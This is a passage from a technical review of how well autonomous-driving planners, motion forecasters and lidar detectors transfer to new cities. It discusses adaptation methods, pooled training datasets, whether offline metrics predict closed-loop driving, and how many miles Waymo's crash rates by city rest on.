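However, most of NOMAD's gain in success goes beyond closing the gap between the Boston policy and an imitation policy trained on local recordings. The imitation policy trained in Singapore reached its goal in only 55.5% of scenarios, 13 points more than the Boston policy, while NOMAD gained about 48 points. The success formula also has no condition about collisions on the way to the goal.

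NOMAD assumes that the map is correct and that the car knows the exact positions and speeds of nearby vehicles. Because these object-level inputs bypass perception, the simulated cars never miss a scooter or misjudge a lane, as a camera-based car might. They also meet only cars that drive the same way they do, so they can't learn local customs that the map doesn't show. Each simulated car makes exactly the position change it chooses, whereas a real car has to brake and steer to get there.

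Choosing the final policy may still require recordings of human driving in the target city. NOMAD produces a series of policies that trade success against realism, and Wang and colleagues suggest that each user pick the balance they prefer, but they calculate realism from such recordings. A company without them could measure success in the simulator but would have to judge realism some other way.

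### A lower offset and worse driving

The diffusion planner in *To Route or to Adapt?* refines random noise into a path for the next 8 seconds. For the leave-one-city-out test on nuPlan, the researchers added a small trainable module and fine-tuned it on the three remaining cities. With Singapore left out, fine-tuning lowered the planner's lateral offset there from 8.64 to 5.60 m. The offset also fell in each of the other three cities when that city was left out.

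This looks like good transfer to a city with left-hand traffic, but the offset doesn't measure how far the planner strays from a correct path. It is

lateral offset = largest |y| along the planned path

where y is the sideways distance from a straight line in the direction of the starting lane. A car that correctly turns right and drives 20 m down the side street has an offset of at least 20 m. One that misses the turn and continues straight ahead has an offset near zero, as does one that never moves.

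In closed-loop simulation, with other cars reacting, fine-tuning lowered the Singapore score from 0.858 to 0.598, even though the planner's offset had improved by 35%. The share of scenarios in which the car stayed on the drivable area fell from 97% to 76%. Closed-loop scores also fell in the other three cities, and the decline was significant in three of the four cities.

Further tests in Japan show that an adaptation method can score well on such a measure without planning well. The unadapted planner had an average offset of 12 to 14 m on three maps outside its training areas. TENT, a test-time method that makes a network's outputs more certain, reduced this to 3.37 m by producing nearly the same path in every scene. Another method kept the offset low by moving the car only 12 m in 8 seconds. P²-TTA also uses a certainty term, so its comparison with the car's actual movement matters.

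Fine-tuning on 20 scenes from one of the three Japanese areas, mixed with scenes from the original training areas, gave a more promising result. The average offset fell from 12.4 to 6.9 m, and forward progress rose from 164 to 187 m. The training reward came from maps and routes, so this method, like NOMAD, needed no recorded driving. But the new scenes contained no other road users, and the researchers haven't tested the planner in closed loop or on a real car.

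### Errors that don't come from the city

Vision-language models, which take in both images and text, can also act as planners. In *Locating and Repairing Domain Shift in VLM Trajectory Planning*, Cui, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well three of them transfer from Boston to Singapore in nuScenes and from Pittsburgh to Miami in Argoverse 2. In one Miami scene, the unadapted planner's trajectory ended 31.1 m from the correct position.

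The planner started from a version trained on nuScenes, where the y-axis points forward, but in Argoverse 2 the x-axis points forward. The planner kept the nuScenes convention, so its path went 15 m sideways when the car had driven 27 m straight ahead. Based on these two distances alone, the planned endpoint was about 31 m from the car's actual endpoint. Cui and colleagues use the scene to illustrate cross-city shift, but the same error would have occurred if both datasets came from one city. They also chose the scene from 50 candidates partly because the unadapted planner did so much worse than theirs. Rotating the unadapted planner's output by 90 degrees would have given a fairer baseline for measuring the effect of moving to Miami.

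Before the main experiments, Cui and colleagues found that the planners were barely using their images. The text input included the car's speed, the distance to the car ahead and that car's speed, which were enough to plan a path. Replacing every image with plain grey changed the error by less than 1%. Moving such a planner to a new city can't show how visual differences, such as unfamiliar buildings, affect its planning. After the researchers removed these speeds and distances from the text and supplied three frames instead of one, grey images raised the error by between 172% and 442%.

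The adaptation method MoLaRx replaces parts of the network's internal features for a Singapore scene with those from a similar Boston scene, and measures how far the planned path moves. It then aligns the layers where image features matter most, fine-tunes those where text features matter, and leaves the rest unchanged. It reduced the average error in Singapore from 4.51 to 4.25 m for the smallest of the three models.

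Cui and colleagues' main measure of adaptation is the Singapore error minus the Boston error, but this difference can be misleading. For the same model, MoLaRx increased it from 2.55 to 3.15 m because the Boston error fell more than the Singapore error. Aligning every layer without further driving training reduced it to 1.65 m, but only by making the planner much worse in both cities, with an error of 9.66 m in Singapore.

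The split between the cities is also unclear. Cui and colleagues list 700 scenes from Boston and 150 from Singapore, but nuScenes has far fewer than 700 labelled scenes from Boston. These counts match the standard nuScenes training and validation sets, which both contain scenes from the two cities. If the researchers used those sets, their "Boston-trained" planners were also trained on scenes from Singapore.

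## Training on many cities and datasets at once

A model adapted to one new city has to be adapted again for the next. The alternative is to train on so many places that a new city contains little that isn't already in the training data. Pooled training clearly helps on the smaller datasets in the pool, but there is much less evidence about its effect on cities outside it.

### More data and more varied data

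A company can enlarge its training set by recording more hours in the same cities or by recording in more cities. Extra hours in Boston add rare events, but only on Boston's roads and under its driving customs. Many published comparisons change both the amount of data and the number of cities, so they can't show which change helped.

The benefit also depends on how the new city relates to the training cities. A model trained in Boston and Las Vegas may cope by interpolation with a city that has narrow streets in some districts and eight-lane junctions in others, because its training data includes both. Singapore requires extrapolation, because traffic keeps left there but keeps right in both training cities. Ten more American cities would make the training set more varied but would not add any roads where traffic keeps left.

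Pooling can even make predictions worse when drivers in two cities respond differently to the same situation. Suppose drivers turning left go ahead of oncoming traffic 80% of the time in one city and 10% in the other. If the input doesn't identify the city, a forecaster trained on equal amounts of data from both learns a probability of 45%, which is wrong in each. Adding the city's name to the input solves this for those two cities, but not for a third, because the network hasn't learned how people drive there.

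### Two million trajectories

Feng and colleagues pooled nuScenes, Argoverse 2 and Waymo's motion data into one training set of 2,012,000 vehicle trajectories. The table compares forecasters trained on this pool with forecasters trained only on the dataset used for testing. The scores are brier-minFDE, where lower is better.

| Forecaster | nuScenes, own data | nuScenes, pooled | Argoverse 2, own data | Argoverse 2, pooled | Waymo, own data | Waymo, pooled |
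|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | 2.86 | 2.27 | 2.08 | 1.99 | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| Wayformer | 3.06 | 2.32 | 2.38 | 2.12 | 2.10 | 2.09 |
| AutoBot | 3.36 | 3.07 | 2.51 | 2.54 | 2.47 | 2.47 |

Training on the pooled datasets cuts MTR's error on nuScenes by a fifth, although nuScenes supplies only 1.6% of the pool. Training on Waymo alone gave an error of 3.10 on nuScenes, so trajectories from elsewhere seem to help most when the training data also includes some local ones. On Waymo, which supplies 89% of the pool, adding the other datasets brings almost no improvement.

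AutoBot gains less than the other two models on nuScenes and gets slightly worse on Argoverse 2. Feng and colleagues attribute this to AutoBot's much smaller size.

Most of MTR's improvement on nuScenes comes from manoeuvres other than driving straight. Its error falls from 4.85 to 2.82 on left turns and from 8.13 to 2.98 on right U-turns, but only from 2.58 to 2.31 on straight driving. For stationary vehicles it rises slightly, from 2.15 to 2.23. By contrast, pretraining on 30,000 computer-generated traffic scenarios didn't help AutoBot, which scored 3.56 on nuScenes with them and 3.55 without them.

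The pool includes training drives from every test dataset, so none of these scores measures performance in an unseen city. They show that foreign recordings can supplement a small local dataset, but don't establish that such recordings can replace it.

To separate variety from amount, Feng and colleagues also trained AutoBot on 30,000 random samples from each dataset.

| Trained on | Tested on nuScenes | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on Waymo |
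|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 3.38 | 4.48 | 6.88 |
| Argoverse 2 | 4.67 | 2.90 | 5.07 |
| Waymo | 4.42 | 4.04 | 3.22 |
| All three | 3.25 | 2.80 | 3.13 |

The Waymo-trained model still transfers best to the other two datasets, so Waymo's advantage comes only partly from size. Training on all 1.8 million Waymo trajectories instead of a random sample of 30,000 lowers AutoBot's error from 4.42 to 3.73 on nuScenes and from 4.04 to 3.23 on Argoverse 2. The smaller sample almost certainly covers all six Waymo cities, so this gain comes from more driving in the same places.

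The combined set in the last row is probably larger than the others. Feng and colleagues don't state its size, but they describe its lower error as a benefit of adding more data, which suggests it holds all 90,000 samples. If so, the row can't show that variety helps at a fixed dataset size. Training on 10,000 samples from each dataset would test that.

### Making datasets compatible

Pooling datasets works only if the same input means the same thing in each one. For example, tracks need a common sampling rate, because the difference in frame rate between nuScenes and Lyft caused errors.

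UniTraj cuts every scenario to 8 seconds and interpolates map points to a spacing of 0.5 m, though interpolation can't restore detail that the coarser maps never recorded. It limits the shared inputs to two-dimensional position, velocity and heading, because not every dataset supplies more. This leaves out Waymo's vehicle dimensions, which can help a model tell a bus from a small car.

Lidar datasets are harder to reconcile. Waymo puts cars and trucks in one vehicle class, while nuScenes separates them. Ranges also differ. The standard KITTI setup uses points up to 70.4 m ahead of the car and none behind, while Waymo's extends 75.2 m in every direction. In *Uni3D*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2023) trained the detector Voxel-RCNN on merged KITTI and Waymo data. When each dataset kept its own range, vehicle AP on Waymo was only 26.9. With a common range and no other adjustment to the merged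 data, it was 74.4.

The common range didn't solve the problem on KITTI, where the merged detector's car AP was 74.5 in bird's-eye view but 32.1 in 3D. A detector trained on KITTI alone scored 80.9 in 3D. Wrong box sizes produce this kind of gap between bird's-eye-view and 3D AP, so the merged detector had probably learned the larger box sizes in Waymo, the larger dataset.

### One lidar detector for several datasets

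Uni3D is a set of additions that lets an existing detector learn from several datasets. After giving the scans a common range, it shifts their heights so that the ground is at the same level. It then normalizes the network's internal features separately for each dataset t:

x̂ = (x − μ_t) ÷ √(v_t + ξ)

Here μ_t and v_t are the feature's mean and variance in that dataset, and ξ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose a feature has a mean of 10 and a variance of 4 in Waymo scans, and a mean of 4 and a variance of 1 in nuScenes scans. A Waymo value of 12 and a nuScenes value of 5 then both become 1, so later layers can treat them alike.

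Another module is designed to find features that are useful in all the datasets and adds them to each dataset's own features. Each dataset also has a separate output layer, trained only on that dataset's labels, so the Waymo layer can learn Waymo's broad vehicle class and wide boxes without applying them to nuScenes.

The table shows AP for Voxel-RCNN as Zhang and colleagues added these parts.

| Training | Waymo vehicles | Waymo pedestrians | nuScenes cars | nuScenes pedestrians |
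|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test dataset only | 75.1 | 75.2 | 39.1 | 17.9 |
| Both datasets merged | 66.7 | 60.4 | 31.7 | 10.0 |
| Heights aligned | 69.4 | 63.4 | 29.0 | 11.0 |
| Separate normalization added | 75.2 | 74.8 | 40.8 | 21.0 |
| Shared-feature module added | 75.3 | 75.5 | 42.2 | 24.4 |

Simply merging the datasets makes the detector worse on both. The full method makes it better on both than single-dataset training does, but nearly all of the gain is on nuScenes, which has the sparser scans.

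Pooling datasets helps most when local labels are scarce. With 5% of the nuScenes training data, Voxel-RCNN had a car AP of 16.2, which rose to 34.4 when Uni3D added KITTI. With all of the nuScenes data, adding KITTI raised the score only from 39.1 to 41.5.

Zhang and colleagues also tested transfer to a new country by evaluating on KITTI without training on it. PV-RCNN trained on Waymo and nuScenes together scored 39.7 in 3D, compared with 37.2 from nuScenes alone and 22.0 from Waymo alone. A KITTI-trained PV-RCNN scored 83.2, so adding Waymo to nuScenes closed only 2.5 points of a 46-point gap. Adapting the Waymo-trained detector with ST3D and KITTI's average car size raised its score to 76.9, and adapting the detector trained on both datasets gave 77.0. For this pair of countries, correcting the car size helped far more than adding a second source dataset.

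Separate output layers are also a problem in a new city, which has no layer of its own. *Uni²Det* (2024) uses a single output layer for all datasets and reports higher scores than Uni3D on every combination tested. It also points out that Uni3D sometimes does worse on Waymo than a model trained on Waymo alone.

Training on datasets one after another, instead of pooling them, can make a model worse on the earlier ones. PV-RCNN scored 75.0 on Waymo after training there, but 44.6 after further training on nuScenes. When Feng and colleagues trained AutoBot on Waymo and then on Argoverse 2, the second step lowered its error by 0.92 on Argoverse 2 but raised it by 0.52 on Waymo. Mixing old examples into the new training data limits such losses. In *To Route or to Adapt?*, fine-tuning a planner on 20 scenes from a new area raised its lateral offset by a total of 17 to 38 m across its four original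 areas, but by only 0.9 m when old scenes were mixed in.

### Drone recordings from Munich

In *DeepUrban*, Selzer and Flohr (2026) present drone recordings of traffic at a crowded junction in Munich, a car park in Sindelfingen, and junctions in Stuttgart and San Francisco. They trained ScePT, which forecasts groups of interacting road users together, on nuScenes combined with these recordings. The table gives ScePT's errors on nuScenes for a single 4-second forecast per road user. The collision score measures how often predicted paths come too close to each other.

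| Training data | Vehicle ADE (m) | Vehicle FDE (m) | Pedestrian ADE (m) | Pedestrian collision score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 0.59 | 3.00 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Munich | 0.60 | 3.05 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| nuScenes and Munich | 0.33 | 1.67 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| nuScenes and all German sites | 0.34 | 1.73 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| nuScenes and all four sites | 0.34 | 1.72 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

Adding Munich cuts vehicle error by 44%, and adding the other sites doesn't reduce it further. But Munich also doubles the training set, from 500 scenes to about 1,000. Selzer and Flohr didn't test whether 500 more scenes from Boston and Singapore would have had the same effect.

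The nuScenes-trained model is also a weak reference, since a model trained only on data from one junction in Munich forecast vehicles in Boston and Singapore almost as well. Selzer and Flohr observe that training on both datasets makes the forecasts more passive, so part of the gain may come from correcting a tendency to predict too much movement.

The pedestrian collision score gets worse as training sites are added, even though pedestrian position error falls slightly. The researchers consider this score less reliable because pedestrians' bounding boxes are imprecise in crowds.

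Adding Sindelfingen and Stuttgart to the training data also made vehicle forecasts worse in San Francisco, where the ADE rose from 0.15 m with the Munich-trained model to 0.18 m. Irregular driving in the car park might be the cause, but the San Francisco validation set has only about 20 scenarios, so the difference could be due to chance. Adding training data from the San Francisco junction lowered the error to 0.11 m.

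### Cities left out of training

Measuring the value of more cities requires keeping the amount of data fixed, varying the number of training cities, and testing in a city that is absent from every training set. *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization* (Jaiswal, 2026) kept the amount fixed but did not exclude the test cities from training. Jaiswal trained a network to predict how its own internal description of a traffic scene would change, and called the prediction error "surprise". Average surprise on Argoverse 2 was 0.273 after training on 63,000 nuPlan scenarios and 0.228 after training on 63,000 scenarios drawn from both datasets.

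About three quarters of that mixed set came from Argoverse 2, so the network had trained on the cities in the test dataset. The result therefore shows the value of local data at least as much as the value of variety. The surprise values are also in each network's own internal units, so a lower value doesn't necessarily mean a better forecast.

*To Route or to Adapt?* includes a test close to extrapolation. Its planner has a separate module for each of four training areas, and the researchers tested it on three new maps in Japan. With the module for the nearest area, the average lateral offset was 4.5 m on a research campus and 4.8 m in a suburb, but 31.9 m in an open park. Unlike all the training areas, the park has no paired lanes in opposite directions. Blending the four modules according to distance reduced the offset slightly on the campus and in the suburb but raised it to 38.9 m in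 the park.

Altering the original training maps worked better in the park. The researchers rotated and bent lanes and removed some lane boundaries. Fine-tuning on the altered maps lowered the offset in the park to 11.1 m without any data from there. However, a planner can also lower its offset by wrongly driving straight on, and these tests used only 24 scenes, so the improvement may not mean better driving.

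### Results from driving companies

Waymo has studied the effect of scale with far more data than the public datasets contain. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, used 447,000 hours of human driving, more than 300 times as much as all the datasets in UniTraj. They trained 84 models with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters and found that the lowest loss for a given amount of computation C follows

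L(C) = aCᵇ + L_∞

where b is negative and L_∞ is a floor that more computation doesn't remove. To use ten times the computation most efficiently, a developer would make the model about 4.3 times as large and train it on about 2.8 times as many examples. Larger models also failed less often in closed-loop simulation, where a failure meant a collision or much more or less progress than the human driver made.

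Baniodeh and colleagues measured the benefit of scale for Waymo's mix of places, which includes San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. They left the effect of the geographic mix to future work, so their scaling curves don't show whether the next 100,000 hours of driving should come from the same cities or new ones.

EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* reports that an end-to-end driving model trained in Britain by the British company Wayve performed poorly at first in the United States, then improved fivefold after training on 100 hours of American driving. Automotive World's *Wayve demonstrates generalizable AI driving in the US* reproduces the company's statement that 500 hours brought the model close to its British performance. A later model, trained on data from both countries, performed three times better in its first German tests than the earlier model had in its first American tests.

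Wayve attributes the German result to varied data, but people drive on the right in both Germany and the United States, so the later model had already been trained on right-hand driving, which was new to the earlier model. German roads may also have been easier for other reasons. EV Magazine describes a more direct comparison, in which adding American data to British data lowered the model's loss in Germany. It doesn't give the size of either training set, so the improvement could have come from the amount of added data rather than its variety.

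Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) describes driving one model in 90 cities under human supervision, without retraining. Wayve had no earlier data from 14% of the cities (about 13) and only sparse data from partners for another 47%. A later company release, published by Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, an investor, put the total at more than 500 cities. These drives show that the model can operate in unfamiliar places with a supervisor on board, but Wayve's account of the first 90 cities gives no scores by city. Comparing how often supervisors intervened in cities with no data, sparse data and plentiful data would show how much local recordings still matter.

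Outside researchers could run a similar test on a public dataset from NVIDIA, which has 1,727 hours of driving from more than 2,500 cities in 25 countries. The dataset averages about 41 minutes per city, so 100 cities would supply about 69 hours. Researchers could train one model on 69 hours from 100 cities and another on 69 hours from 1,000 cities, then test both in countries that neither training set includes.

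## Whether offline accuracy losses predict safety on the road in a new city

A company that opens a driverless service in a new city needs to know how often its cars will crash there. Most of the losses described so far come from offline tests, which score a model on recorded drives. Treating such a loss as a sign of more crashes takes four assumptions:

1. The tested model resembles the one in the car.
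2. Its additional errors change the car's path.
3. The changed paths lead to more crashes.
4. Nothing else in the system prevents those crashes.

Together they form a product:

extra crashes per mile = extra errors per mile × share of errors that change the path × share of changed paths that head for a crash × share of those crashes that nothing else prevents

Suppose a detector makes 10 more errors per mile in a new city. If 1% of those errors change the car's path, one in 10,000 changed paths would cause a crash without other safeguards, and those safeguards prevent 90% of the crashes, the result is one extra crash per million miles. An offline test measures only the increase in errors. The other three rates are much harder to measure, and they can differ between cities. A path that drifts half a metre towards the kerb may be harmless on a wide road in Las Vegas but not on a narrow one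 in Boston.

### The tested model and the deployed one

The best reason to take published accuracy losses seriously is that companies and academic researchers use similar networks. The models that Baniodeh and colleagues trained at Waymo build on Wayformer, one of the forecasters that lost accuracy in UniTraj when moved from one dataset to another. After brief fine-tuning, the Waymo models could plan a path along a given route.

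The training data differ much more, because operators don't withhold the new city's data from training as a cross-city experiment does. Waymo (2023) says that human specialists drive the cars first on test trips to unfamiliar regions. According to Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025), the company then compares its software's performance in each new city with a proven baseline, looks for local characteristics and refines the model where necessary. Waymo also reports that each new city requires fewer of these changes.

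A source-only score therefore describes the model before the company adapts it to the new city, while the adapted model is the one that carries passengers. The score can still help the company estimate how much local data to collect.

### From an error to a different path

Only some perception errors change the vehicle's path. For example, a KITTI-trained detector tends to underestimate the length of cars in Waymo's dataset. If the error is at the far end of a car ahead, a vehicle behind it still stops in the right place. The same error matters more when the vehicle is overtaking, because it has to judge where the other car ends.

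Karnchanachari and colleagues measured how much such errors affect a planner in nuPlan. They added random noise to the sizes, positions and headings of surrounding road users, and set the amount of noise by comparing the detections a car makes while driving with the more accurate tracks computed afterwards. In closed loop, the planner's score fell only from 0.67 to 0.64.

That small loss doesn't show that perception errors in a new city are harmless. The noise shifted and resized road users but didn't remove any, and its amount reflected how detectors normally perform, not how they perform in an unfamiliar city. A wrongly learned car size also recurs in every frame, unlike random noise.

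### A Las Vegas planner in three other cities

Another nuPlan experiment provides the most direct evidence on how offline losses relate to driving in a new city. Karnchanachari and colleagues trained UrbanDriver, a planner that imitates human drivers, only on recordings from Las Vegas, then tested it in all four nuPlan cities in open loop and closed loop. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Tested in | Open loop | Closed loop, replayed traffic | Closed loop, reacting traffic |
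|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Boston | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Pittsburgh | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Singapore | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

On average, the open-loop score was 53.8% lower in the three new cities than in Las Vegas. The closed-loop score was 35.1% lower with replayed traffic and 41.5% lower with reacting traffic.

Results varied widely between cities around these averages. In Singapore, the open-loop score and the closed-loop score with reacting traffic fell by almost the same proportion (69% and 68%). In Boston, they fell by 37% and 12%. The open-loop losses ranked the new cities in the same order as the closed-loop losses, but Boston's open-loop loss was about three times its closed-loop loss. The matching order is weak evidence, because the rankings of three cities would match by chance one time in six.

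The percentages are also hard to compare because the scores measure different things. The open-loop score depends on how close the planned path and heading are to the human driver's. The closed-loop score covers at-fault collisions, staying on the road, progress, speed limits and comfort. UrbanDriver's closed-loop score could not fall as far, since it was only 0.57 even in Las Vegas. Karnchanachari and colleagues conclude that the relationship between the two kinds of score is fairly weak, and that planners need to improve in closed loop before researchers work on larger generalization problems.

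These losses are drops rather than transfer gaps because the experiment included no planners trained in the other cities. Overlap between training and test streets may also have raised the Las Vegas scores. As in NOMAD's simulations, the planner received the position of every nearby vehicle, so a car that has to detect vehicles with cameras could do worse.

### Offline error and driving quality across planners

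Researchers have doubted for years that offline error predicts driving quality. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) found that two models with the same prediction error could drive very differently. Suitable validation data and a better error measure made the offline results more informative.

*What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (2023) later found a similar problem with motion forecasts. Their average displacement error on a fixed dataset had no significant correlation with how well a planner drove when it used them. Scoring only the best of several predicted paths gave a closer correlation. The correlation was strong when the researchers measured the error in the situations that arose while the planner drove.

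*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, gives several reasons why open-loop and closed-loop results can conflict. Open-loop tests penalize safe paths that differ from the human driver's, and they never require a planner to recover from its own mistakes. Closed-loop results depend on the simulator and on the controller that turns a path into steering and braking.

*iPad* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compiles Bench2Drive results in which planners with lower offline L2 error do not always get better closed-loop driving scores. Two versions of the TCP planner have the same L2 error, 1.70 m, but driving scores of 40.7 and 59.9. The paper's own planner has a higher L2 error than UniAD, another end-to-end planner (0.97 m against 0.73 m), but a better driving score (65.0 against 45.8).

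Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published scores to test which offline measures agree with closed-loop results on Bench2Drive. They used rank correlation (ρ), which is 1 when two measures rank the planners in the same order and −1 when the order is reversed. Lower L2 error is better, so perfect agreement between L2 error and driving score would give −1.

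| Offline measure | Planners | ρ with closed-loop driving score |
|---|---|---|
| L2 error | 7 | −0.36 |
| PDMS, the full NAVSIM score | 8 | 0.90 |
| Progress only | 8 | 0.83 |
| Staying on the road only | 8 | 0.71 |
| Time to collision only | 8 | 0.59 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions only | 8 | 0.45 |

The reported correlation for L2 error, −0.36, isn't statistically significant (p = 0.43), and recalculating it from the scores in the paper gives a weaker −0.14. But seven planners are too few to rule out a strong relationship, since a rough 95% confidence interval around −0.36 runs from −0.88 to 0.54. The interval for PDMS is about 0.55 to 0.98. The L2 and PDMS results aren't directly comparable, because only three planners appear in both sets and the two sets of closed-loop scores follow different rules.

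A high driving score on Bench2Drive also does not necessarily mean a low risk of crashing. The score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction, so a planner must make progress as well as avoid collisions to score well. This may be why progress predicts the score better than collision avoidance does. The eight planners also differ little in collision avoidance, with scores between 97.8 and 99.5.

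SafeDrive, one of the eight, has the best NAVSIM results for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, but ranks only fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly. But they also explain that the scoring rules behind these results report slow driving separately, so running out of time on a route is a more likely cause.

The correlation of 0.90 was calculated across planning methods, not across cities. If moving to Singapore lowered every planner's PDMS by 10 points, the planners' ranking and the correlation could stay the same, and neither would show how much worse the cars drove. To predict the effect of a new city, researchers would have to test one planner in many cities and compare how much its offline and closed-loop performance fell in each. The nuPlan experiment did this for only three new cities.

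The scaling study by Baniodeh and colleagues is the best evidence that offline and closed-loop results can improve together, because they compared versions of one design and adjusted each to drive about equally assertively. They suggest that earlier studies found little agreement between the two because those studies compared planners with different designs, sizes and training objectives.

This result is encouraging because a cross-city test also keeps the design fixed. But extra training probably improves many skills at once, while a new city may disrupt only a few, such as turning across traffic when driving on the left. The risk at junctions could then rise sharply with little change in the average offline error.

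### Maps, spare sensors and restricted areas

Robotaxis have safeguards that most benchmarks leave out. For example, a stored HD map can supply the lanes that an online mapper gets wrong in a new city. The Next Web's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa* reports that Waymo planned to start mapping Munich in the autumn for a service in late 2027. With such a map, online mapping errors matter mainly where the road has changed since the company mapped it.

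Operators can also limit where and when their cars drive. Waymo's cars are supposed to stop safely when conditions deteriorate, and they can request information from remote staff in unusual situations. Quartz (2026) reports that the company trained in the Sierra Nevada, Michigan and New York to prepare for snow in Denver.

Additional sensors can compensate for each other's errors only if they don't fail on the same objects. Suppose a camera detector and a lidar detector each miss 1 in 20 objects of an unfamiliar type. The car then misses 1 in 400 if the misses are independent, but still 1 in 20 if both detectors miss the same objects. A new city can make shared misses more likely, because an unusual vehicle may be unfamiliar to both detectors.

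The other safeguards have gaps too. A map doesn't show that Pittsburgh drivers often turn left ahead of oncoming traffic, and a car that stops in a traffic lane can itself cause a crash. Offline failures are therefore worth investigating even when the complete system has several layers of protection.

### Crash rates by city

Waymo's published crash data cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026. The table gives crashes per million miles and compares them with Waymo's estimates for human drivers in the same areas. It includes crashes that other road users caused.

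| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Injury crashes, Waymo | Injury crashes, humans | Serious-injury crashes, Waymo | Serious-injury crashes, humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 0 | 0.22 |

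Waymo's injury crash rate varies much less between cities than the human rate does. It also doesn't rise steadily from the company's older locations to its newer ones. Atlanta's rate is higher than Phoenix's, but it is based on only about seven crashes, and its 95% interval is about 0.3 to 1.7 per million miles.

These results are good evidence that Waymo's whole system can work in several American cities. We can learn much less from them about transfer to a new city, because Waymo collected local data before launching and kept improving its software. The published rates pool all software versions, so a city that opened later has a larger share of miles with newer software.

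Many crashes also depend on what other drivers do. Front-to-rear collisions account for 88 of Waymo's roughly 182 injury crashes. A better planner could hardly prevent another driver from running into a robotaxi waiting at a red light, although unnecessary hard braking could contribute to other front-to-rear collisions.

Waymo's engineers have published similar comparisons in peer-reviewed journals. According to InsideEVs, in one covering 56.7 million miles up to January 2025, Waymo's vehicles had significantly lower crash rates than human drivers. Only about 800,000 of those miles were driven in Austin.

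An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US road safety organization, used crash reports that companies must submit to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that the study counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 of these crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

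Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. The Austin figure is based on only about 555,000 miles, according to Collision Repair Mag. At the overall human rate, that distance would produce two or three crashes, so one more or one fewer would change the percentage greatly.

San Francisco had the smallest reduction of the three larger samples in the IIHS study, but it has the largest reduction of all five cities in Waymo's injury data, at 90%. The studies cover different periods and kinds of crash, and Waymo also adjusts the human crash rates to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The ranking of cities by safety relative to human drivers therefore depends partly on how researchers make the comparison.

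The federal data can't show whether cars from companies other than Waymo crash more often in new cities. Companies have to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate.

Nobody appears to have compared a system's crash rates by city with its offline losses. Waymo's crash data don't include offline scores for each city, and the research models with published transfer gaps have no record of driverless miles. Waymo could make the comparison if it had tested each model on the new city's recordings before training on them. But five cities would provide little evidence, because the rank correlation would be significant in a standard two-sided test only if the offline losses and crash rates put all five in exactly the same order.

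### How many miles a crash rate takes

The newest cities are the ones where an estimate is most needed, and they have the fewest miles. If crashes occur independently at a rate of r per mile, the probability of having none in n miles is

P(no crashes) = e^(−rn)

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

r = −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

A company needs to drive about 3 million miles without a crash to show that its crash rate is below one per million miles. A fleet of 100 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would take 300 days to cover that distance. If one crash occurs, the required distance rises to about 4.7 million miles.

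The same calculation shows how much Waymo's record of no serious-injury crashes means in three cities.

| City | Upper bound from 3 ÷ n (per million miles) | Human rate (per million miles) | Crashes expected at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 0.04 | 0.15 | 10.1 |
| Austin | 0.14 | 0.17 | 3.6 |
| Atlanta | 0.35 | 0.22 | 1.9 |

The Los Angeles result is convincing. In Atlanta, drivers with the human crash rate would have a 15% chance of covering the same distance without a serious-injury crash. Austin is borderline. Its one-sided upper bound is below the human rate, but the two-sided intervals Waymo uses increase the numerator from 3 to 3.7, which raises the bound to 0.18, just above the human rate.

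Even less is known shortly after a launch. In its September release notes, Waymo (2025) listed no reported crashes in Atlanta but made no comparison with human drivers because the mileage was too low. In November 2025, the company announced driverless operations in Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, but the data up to June 2026 include no crash rate for any of them.

Fatal crash rates take even longer to measure. Showing that the rate is below one per 100 million miles would require driving 300 million miles without a fatal crash, more than Waymo's cars had driven in total by June 2026.

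Small changes in the rate of common crashes are also hard to detect. Suppose a new city raises Waymo's overall rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles by 20%. Detecting this increase with 80% probability, using a one-sided test at the 5% level, would take roughly 245 million miles of driving, enough to expect about 165 crashes at the old rate. The company would have replaced the software many times by then.

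### What offline tests can establish

Offline tests are attractive because they need no crashes and take far less time than road tests. A company can run a model on thousands of recorded scenes before carrying passengers, then repeat the test on the same scenes after a change. If the planner leaves the road in 50 of 1,000 scenes with the old software and 100 with the new, engineers can see the problem immediately and look at each failure.

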